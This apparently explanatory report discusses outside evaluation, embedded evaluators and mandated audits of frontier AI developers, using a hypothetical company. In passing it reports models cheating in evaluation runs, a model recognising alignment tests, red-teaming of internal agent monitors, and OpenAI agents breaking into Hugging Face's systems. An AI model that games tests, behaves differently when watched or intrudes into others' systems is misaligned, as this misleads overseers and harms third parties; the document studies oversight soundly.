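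METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 is an example of careful testing. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human would need. Its first estimate was about 13 hours. Its staff then read the successful runs, found that the model had cheated in some of them, and lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A firm that reported 13 hours would have overstated the result by a factor of about two, and readers could not have detected the error from the score.

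Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that a high score might lead to retraining or a blocked release, and the model still answered correctly. The score alone was reassuring, but Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found clear signs in 52 per cent of the samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, against none in the comparison condition. Apollo reported both results. Larkfield should look for that habit in a candidate's past work, because a company cannot safely act on a result if the evaluator reports only the reassuring half.

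The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to have expertise in the particular risk, such as biosecurity, as well as general skill in evaluation. It concedes that few people have both this expertise and skill in drawing out a model's abilities. Larkfield should therefore ask for the names of the people who will do the work, since a firm may list a biologist on its website who isn't available.

The security check matters because reviewers may see how a company protects its models. Benaroch's 2021 study, which Homewood and colleagues cite, found 247 third-party cyber incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. As in other sensitive industries, a company can vet reviewers as it vets its own recruits, give each one access only to the files their task requires, log what they open, and keep the most sensitive papers in a supervised reading room. Homewood and colleagues also recommend appointing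 a member of staff to deal with the reviewers and running an internal check first, so that outsiders don't spend expensive days on faults the company could have found itself.

### Agreeing how deep the review goes

The contract sets what the reviewer may see and publish, which can matter as much as who the reviewer is. Homewood and colleagues propose three packages for a compliance review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
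|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents, statements by management | Also internal procedures, approval emails and staff interviews | Also daily communications, system logs and the models themselves |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
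| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result; selected parties get a summary | A summary; selected parties get detailed results |
| Response to a breach | No delay to any action | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

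A control is a specific arrangement that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Larkfield's framework requires the head of safety to sign before release, and a matching control might be release software that blocks publication of a model until she has signed. The reviewer tests a random selection of these controls. Building the list costs money, and a list that is too rigid can hinder the response to a new danger, but having one prevents arguments over what a vague promise meant.

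The minimalist package would miss Larkfield's breach. An organisation chart shows that the company has a head of safety, and board minutes may show that she can stop a release, but neither shows when she signed. Management could add a written statement, perhaps a sincere one, that it had followed the framework. Larkfield could then truthfully announce that a Big Four firm had reviewed its compliance, but most readers would take the announcement to mean far more than it did.

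Under the more ambitious package, the reviewers would see the approval email and find the late signature. They still could not confirm that the filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests, because that requires the technical evidence in the comprehensive package. Homewood and colleagues consider the two lighter packages achievable in a leading company's first review. Of those two, only the more ambitious one is worth buying if the company wants outsiders to believe the result.

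Companies can mix the packages, but some combinations waste money. An evaluation firm can contribute little if its only evidence is board minutes, and a detailed list of controls is useless to a reviewer who cannot see whether the controls operate.

Even under the comprehensive package, the company controls the consequences of the review. It defines the "key areas" in advance and, in one version that Homewood and colleagues describe, counts itself as non-compliant only on the findings it agrees with. A company could therefore accept every minor criticism and dispute the one that would delay a release. To prevent this, the contract could specify which actions must wait until the company fixes a fault and let the reviewer decide when it has done so.

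### What companies keep for themselves

The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' practices and does not set standards for them. Developers decide whether to commission an outside assessment, for what purpose, when and in how much depth. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold. But the company uses its own tests to judge how close the model is to that threshold, so if those tests are too weak, it will also commission too little outside testing to show that they are.

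The Forum wants assessors to be rigorous, independent in their judgement and able to protect secrets, and it leaves the developer to decide whether a candidate qualifies. It also advises developers to share only the minimum information necessary. An assessor who doesn't know which documents exist would find it hard to dispute the developer's view of what is necessary.

OpenAI names several of its assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular, and says it supports a diverse group of qualified organisations. It does not explain how it chooses them in either its 2025 account or its 2026 playbook, so outsiders cannot tell whether it considered other firms or why it preferred the ones it hired. OpenAI also decides when an evaluation needs deeper access.

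The OpenAI playbook also gives the company influence over how its models are tested. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on how to draw out its models' full abilities, and it asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. OpenAI has good reason to do this, because it knows its models best and an evaluator with a crude harness would make them look safer than they are. Evaluators are also free to add their own methods to the baseline. But a small team with two weeks and a fixed budget may never get beyond the baseline, and then OpenAI will have designed much of the test that is supposed to check its work. Evaluators should report which parts of the setup came from the company.

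### Who has promised a compliance review

In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues named Anthropic and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, as two companies that had committed to outside reviews of compliance with their frameworks. G42's commitment may have changed since then, so anyone relying on it would need to check the current edition of its framework.

Anthropic's promise of a third-party compliance review remained in its policy after the complete rewrite of February 2026. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company will commission a review "on approximately an annual basis" of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Anthropic can decide which commitments are the main ones. The review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes", so it could establish that Anthropic published a risk report on time but not that the report was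 right. The policy sets independence conditions for reviewers of risk reports and gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve them. The compliance clause contains no equivalent, and it does not oblige Anthropic to name the reviewer or publish the result.

Neither company appears to have published the result of such a review. Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy, updated to May 2026, does not mention one. By May 2025, Anthropic had promised a review about once a year, so at least one should have taken place by now. But Anthropic did not promise to announce these reviews, so the lack of an announcement does not show whether one happened.

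The nearest thing on record is a review that Anthropic did of itself in October 2024. It reported four shortfalls:

- It had finished a round of evaluations three days late.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading the policy required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best.
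- In one domain, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It was more candid than most companies in publishing them, and the third is serious enough that a company mainly concerned with its image would have left it out. But Anthropic also chose the remedies. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and rewrote the policy on the safety margin. Both changes may have been sensible, since rushed tests are often unreliable. An outside reviewer would have had no authority to prevent the changes, but could have told readers whether there were more than four cases and whether "minimal" was a fair description of the risk.

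### A small pool of evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, though it gives no count. Much of the advice on selection nevertheless assumes that a company has several good candidates. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the same access as the public, while a few had early or privileged access. Companies often use the same organisations. METR, for example, tests OpenAI's models, advised on gpt-oss and reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

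Experience with confidential material is hard to acquire because evaluators need privileged access to gain it, and companies prefer evaluators who already have it. Some companies add to the difficulty by not naming their evaluators, so other companies cannot seek them out, as Brundage and colleagues point out. They propose an accreditation programme with several tiers, which would let a new firm prove itself without winning a contract from a frontier company.

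In practice, the company has a stronger bargaining position than the evaluator, even though evaluators are scarce and hard to replace. The company controls the access that the evaluator needs, and it can usually release its model without an outside evaluation.

The shortage also makes it harder to avoid conflicts of interest. Homewood and colleagues advise against using a compliance reviewer who sells the company other services, such as model evaluations. Yet their more ambitious package adds an evaluation firm, and the few qualified firms may already test the company's models. Suppose Larkfield finds three candidates who understand virology tests. One can't meet its security requirements, another has no free staff for five months, and the third designed the test that Larkfield wants judged. Larkfield could postpone its review or let the accountants work without a specialist. If it hires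 the third firm, it should at least disclose the connection and ask a different biologist to examine that part of the work.

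## Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. This arrangement addresses a common complaint about testing from outside. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers working from outside often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous and less certain.

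By the end of November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give evaluators access on new terms, but only METR's team at Anthropic had access close to an employee's.

### What a visitor cannot see

A tester who visits Larkfield two weeks before a release can establish that the filter stops 97 dangerous requests in 100. An evaluator who has worked there since the spring can also find out how the model became dangerous. She can compare checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and see that its virology score jumped after someone added new data. She can watch how the model behaves when Larkfield's own programmers use it, months before customers get access. She might also read a manager's suggestion in the company's internal chat that they release the model on Friday and get the head of safety's signature afterward, when she returns from leave.

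The chat message is evidence about compliance, and the virology scores are evidence about the model. An embedded team can collect both, so it could answer the two questions for which Larkfield would otherwise need accountants and an evaluation firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists similar tasks. Embedded evaluators can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and look for blind spots.

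Conversations with staff are especially useful because an outsider doesn't know which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees tell evaluators what they are missing. For example, an engineer may mention that his team switched off a monitor that the evaluators wouldn't have known to ask about.

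Short stays inside AI companies had already produced findings. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities in systems that customers cannot reach. But these evaluators had a single task and left after finishing it.

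### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Embedded evaluation was the first of his three proposals, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors.

Under the proposal, each frontier company would give a team of third-party evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. They would examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei wrote that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts"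 whether a company does what it claims, and he described them as permanent.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His post left the details open, so the value of his promise depended on the agreements OpenAI would sign. It is fair to judge those agreements by Amodei's proposal, under which evaluators would have ongoing, employee-like access and would check compliance.

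### Faculty and METR at Anthropic

Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would lead its first embedded evaluation. Faculty's work includes testing models and their safeguards, trying to make the models misbehave, and assessing alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for this directly but wants pooled or government funding in the long term. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

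Accenture has another reason to care how Anthropic's models look. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Even if Faculty charged no fee, a damning report on Claude would hurt a business in which Accenture, Faculty's parent company, has invested heavily.

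On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings. Anthropic's payments to Faculty need not violate those terms if the fee is flat, but Accenture's Claude business is much harder to reconcile with them.

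Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, differs in most of these respects. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees are not allowed access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

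The exclusion of architecture is the most likely to hinder a reviewer, because a model's design can affect how well anyone can monitor it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment, which leaves Anthropic to judge when they do.

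METR funds its own work with AI companies. It states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for this work, although the companies provide access and tokens, which amount to free use of their models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to pay six people. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This does not fully answer the criticism, because it does not rule out money from investors in those companies or personal ties that involve no money.

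Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing the redacted material. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR says its report will describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations. Press accounts mention no end date for the arrangement. They also mention no duty to report to a regulator or to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so publication appears to be the team's main way of holding the company to account.

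These terms are the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is now in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, and the top tier adds employee-like access. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights. Faculty, which Anthropic had introduced as an embedded evaluator, therefore had less freedom than METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic does not pay.

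METR's reports are written under different terms, so anyone relying on one should look for its statement of terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the lighter of METR's two reviews of the August risk report, even though that review came out five days after the company announced that it had no veto over the embedded team.

METR's position has changed a great deal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier account in which METR called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "informal" pilots and said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments.

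### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its own programme. Their tasks are narrower than the task Amodei had described.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
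| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

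Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so the model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR will examine saved versions of the model and records of its behaviour from this training run, looking for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the run.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's announcement that it will offer the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the task, these include source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is far more than most visiting testers get. A narrow question can also be an advantage when a team has only a few months. For example, one of the claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use. A tester who received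 only the finished model could not investigate that claim.

But the terms give OpenAI a lot of control over the people involved. In many cases it approves each member of the assessing team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions on Apollo also appear in Apollo's own announcement.) If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. That makes it a bad way for such an employee to report that a manager ignored a failed test.

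Apollo may not publish a finding based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which gives it some leverage. The confirmation requirement addresses OpenAI's legitimate concern about hearsay, but it makes interviews much less useful as evidence than they would be in an ordinary investigation.

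None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) praises the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for anyone concerned with safety frameworks. Larkfield could host all four teams and give each of them everything it needed, and they might still never hear about the late signature. OpenAI and Transluce hope to begin a second assessment in early 2027, which would come closer to such a check because Transluce would learn how evaluation results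 inform decisions to release a model.

The first phase does not fulfil Altman's September promise, and assessors still have to negotiate for access that he offered publicly. OpenAI presents the phase as support for its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, which are separate from that promise. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why anyone was still negotiating after what Altman had promised. OpenAI says it intends to widen the programme.

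Goodfire's role, which is supplementation in the Frontier Model Forum's terms, is the least like an independent check. Goodfire helps OpenAI's researchers debug training and improve alignment, and it will publish some of what it learns.

### Investigations after an incident

An investigator who arrives after an incident needs much the same access as an embedded evaluator, but has to get it from a company in crisis. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI, and METR took no payment. On 28 July, METR had published its view of which questions such an investigation should answer, what access it might require and how investigators should share their findings.

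The three investigators initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The title of their report, which METR published on 26 August, describes the investigation as "brief". They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in the report that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Because OpenAI gave the investigators access to more material than they had time to read, a longer visit might have improved the report more than additional files.

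METR's embedded team at Anthropic would not have to wait for an invitation, because its right to publish covers incidents and its members already know the systems and the staff. A list of METR's publications up to 5 November includes no report on an incident at Anthropic, but it also omits the OpenAI investigation, so it is weak evidence that METR had not published an incident report on Anthropic.

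### What embedding costs

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He argues that six people with an employee's access also face an employee's volume of documents and will spend most of their time keeping up. His point about numbers is sound, and the six days at OpenAI support it. It matters even more that a regulator sends the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

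Familiarity is harder to measure. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess will come to like some of them, and may accept a friendly engineer's explanation that they would have checked from a stranger. They may also adopt the company's idea of what counts as a normal risk. Nobody yet knows how much this affects embedded evaluators of AI, because the METR team's arrangement was only weeks old in November. Rotating staff would help, but each replacement would need months to learn what the previous evaluator knew.

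Anthropic's security rules could make it harder to notice if the embedded METR team starts to think like the company. The team works in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also shuts out the colleagues best placed to notice such a change. Before the team publishes a major conclusion, one or two METR researchers who have never worked at Anthropic could review the evidence under the same confidentiality terms.

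METR takes no fee, but it depends on companies for access. Working at both Anthropic and OpenAI makes it less dependent on either, but losing access to one would still seriously damage its work. Hosts can also end visiting testers' access, so this risk is a reason to write better contracts, not to prefer visits to embedding.

A ban on vetoes protects a report that evaluators have already written, but the company could still remove them the following month. If Larkfield wanted its evaluators to be candid, it could commit to a fixed two-year term and end it early only for a breach of security or confidentiality. The evaluators could have the right to announce any early termination or cut in their access, along with the reason Larkfield gave, and to finish and publish work based on what they had already seen. Larkfield could still decline to renew the contract after two years, unless a law required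 it to have evaluators.

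## Audits that governments request or require but companies commission

In July 2026, Illinois required the largest AI companies to undergo outside audits but let them choose the auditor. The European Union's Code of Practice takes much the same approach to testing models. Six companies made a looser commitment in a White House accord they signed in September 2026. The three arrangements cover different matters, so a report written for one may not satisfy another.

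| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
| What the outsider examines | Whether the company kept to its framework and met its publication duties | The model | Whether internal controls work as intended |
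| How often | Every year from 2028 | For each new model, with exemptions | Not stated |
| Independence | No financial interest in either direction; the fee may not depend on the result | No financial, operational or managerial dependence on the company | Required but undefined |
| Who receives the findings | The company, then the state and the public with redactions | The company and the EU's AI Office | A committee of the company's board |
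| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None under the Code; fines under the AI Act | None |

### What Illinois requires

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law built on the same template, after California's and New York's, and calls the mandatory audit its most notable addition. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

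As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit that covers a single section of the law. That section obliges a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so the auditor has to compare the company's conduct with its own promises. At Larkfield, the auditor would need to find out when the head of safety signed, but would have no ground for objecting to the 60 per cent threshold, because the Act lists the topics a framework must address without setting a minimum standard for any of them. The audit is therefore mainly a compliance review, though the auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

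The duties to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so a company could breach both and still receive a clean audit report.

Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify with no such experts on its permanent staff. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", which would surely include shares but might not include a large consulting contract.

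In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), Malackowski and Malackowski correctly note that Illinois has no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors, though they co-founded an AI assurance company and would benefit if a profession of AI auditors developed. Their claim that the Act forbids evaluation firms to audit companies with which they have research relationships is less convincing. An unpaid research relationship gives neither party a financial interest in the other, so the Act would not obviously exclude METR, for example.

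The auditor's report must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest. The company receives the report first and must, within 30 days, publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The company makes the redactions and must describe and justify them, but the auditor has no role in judging whether they are fair. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a version "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

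The Attorney General can sue a company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, but the Act contains no penalty for a careless auditor. A company's first violation carries a maximum penalty of $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. An unfavourable audit may harm the company more through its reputation than through fines. But a deviation from the framework that the auditor reports can also be evidence of a separate violation, so the company has a legal reason to prefer an auditor who finds none.

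### Objections to the Illinois audit

Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of startups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Most of this objection doesn't hold, because the audits would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford lawyers.

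CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a better objection from the industry group TechNet, which argued that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. If a framework commits a company to outside testing "as appropriate", two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same release, and the company could hire whichever one it expected to agree with it. Amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the report, but did not create a common standard for judging compliance.

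The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit duty may make Illinois more vulnerable to a federal challenge than California or New York, whose laws the federal government has not challenged. The Act lets a company comply instead with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document, if that federal standard requires equivalent incident reporting and independent audits.

Nobody has yet audited a company under the Act. Most of the Act takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the audit requirement starts a year later. Companies must retain an auditor annually, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

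### What California and New York left out

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit in its final form. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. With each new model, the developer must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, and it can comply by reporting that none were. New York amended the RAISE Act to take much the same approach.

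A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, and an early draft of the RAISE Act also required an annual audit, but legislators removed both requirements.

In 2024, both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to commission an annual compliance audit from 2026, publish a redacted report and send a copy to the Attorney General. Developers would have chosen their own auditors, as in Illinois. But a state agency would have written binding rules for the audits, and the bill would have prohibited auditors from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact in their reports. Illinois adopted much of SB 1047's structure but neither of these protections, so it has fewer ways to make a lenient auditor do the job properly.

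### The EU's duty to use external evaluators

The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. *LawAI Research Notes II* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories in September 2025, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign. Companies outside the Code must still comply with the Act but can show compliance another way. According to the same notes, the Act explicitly provides for third-party audits only in its separate rules for high-risk systems.

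Signatories of the Code commit to having "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and the company must not control their conclusions. The Code does not specify how much income from one company counts as dependence.

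A company may skip external evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through a full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code. This spares companies from paying for new outside tests of every minor variant. But the company makes the comparison itself, partly with simple benchmarks, and may miss a danger that an outsider would have found.

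The other exemption applies if the company searches early and still finds nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The company can then proceed without external evaluation, but must account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not quantify that uncertainty or require a wider safety margin for it, so the company may conclude that it doesn't affect the decision.

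A company could also make its own search fail by offering poor terms. If Larkfield offered evaluators a small budget and ten days of testing over Christmas, good firms would probably decline, and Larkfield would have a genuine list of refusals to show. Anyone judging a company's claim that it couldn't find an evaluator should ask what terms it offered, as well as the dates of its call.

If the company used no external evaluators, it must justify that in the Model Report it sends to the EU's AI Office. If it did use them, it must explain why it chose them and include any available reports from them. Illinois does not require companies to explain their choice. After release, signatories must also give a sufficient number of external evaluators free access to the model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. This gives others a chance to test the findings of the evaluators the company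 chose.

The Code requires a check at least once a year on whether the company has followed its framework, but the company may do the check itself.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, a hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. The Code has no fines of its own, and departing from it does not automatically breach the Act, so the Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act itself. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

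### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, outside assessment and oversight by a board committee. Under a clause quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

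The one-page agreement does not define independence, require publication, or specify what qualifications the partner needs, how often it reports or what it may see. The term "auditor or evaluator" could cover both a firm that inspects a year of internal records and one that spends a week trying to get past a filter. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, although the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards.

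The accord also judges controls by whether they operate as the company intended. If Larkfield intended its filter to stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests, a filter that stopped 90 per cent would meet that standard. The quoted terms do not mention published safety frameworks, so a company could satisfy the accord and still break its own framework.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the agreement is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

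The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more favourable. It supports letting companies choose auditors who need no government licence, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a signatory for breaking a public promise. Such a case might succeed against a company that hired no auditor, but would be much harder to bring against one that hired a weak auditor, because the company could argue that it had kept its promise.

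Following the accord would not exempt a company from the Illinois audit, because the Act accepts only federal documents that set standards for incident reporting, and the accord sets none.

### Larkfield plans its reviews for 2028

Suppose Larkfield is large enough to fall under the Illinois Act, has signed the EU Code and intends to release a new model in June 2028. It could plan the year like this:

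- **January:** Larkfield publishes a call for evaluators, open for 20 business days, which states the budget, the access and the weeks available for testing.
- **March to May:** The chosen evaluators test the model. Larkfield puts their report and its reasons for choosing them into the Model Report for the AI Office.
- **June:** Larkfield releases the model.
- **September to November:** An auditor checks the year's conduct against the framework, including the June release.
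- **December:** Larkfield publishes the audit summary and redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the Illinois authorities.

An evaluation firm that had learned to audit records could both test the model in the spring and carry out the autumn audit. Alternatively, an evaluation firm could do the spring tests and then join an accounting firm for the audit. Either way, Larkfield would save money because the evaluators would already know its systems. It could also use the audit's assessment of internal controls to meet the accord. But another specialist should examine any part of the audit that depends on the evaluators' tests.

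Suppose two firms, Marlow and Finch, bid for Larkfield's autumn audit. Both charge a flat fee, own no shares in Larkfield and have the required expertise. Marlow treats any release without the head of safety's prior signature as a material deviation. Finch mentions in its pitch that it counts a signature within a week of release as substantial compliance. If the head of safety signs late again, Marlow will report it to the public and the Attorney General, while Finch will find the same date but may leave it out of its report. Larkfield can lawfully hire Finch because its standard is more lenient, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

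Larkfield can also lawfully time the audit to its advantage, because the Act does not specify which months an audit must cover. If Larkfield commissioned the audit in February instead of September, no auditor would need to look at the June release until 2029.

The EU Code makes it somewhat harder for Larkfield to choose a friendly evaluator, because it must explain its choice to the AI Office. But the explanation concerns the evaluators' qualifications. A well-qualified firm can still be reluctant to press a client, and the AI Office can't tell that from the firm's certificates.

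### Why governments let companies choose

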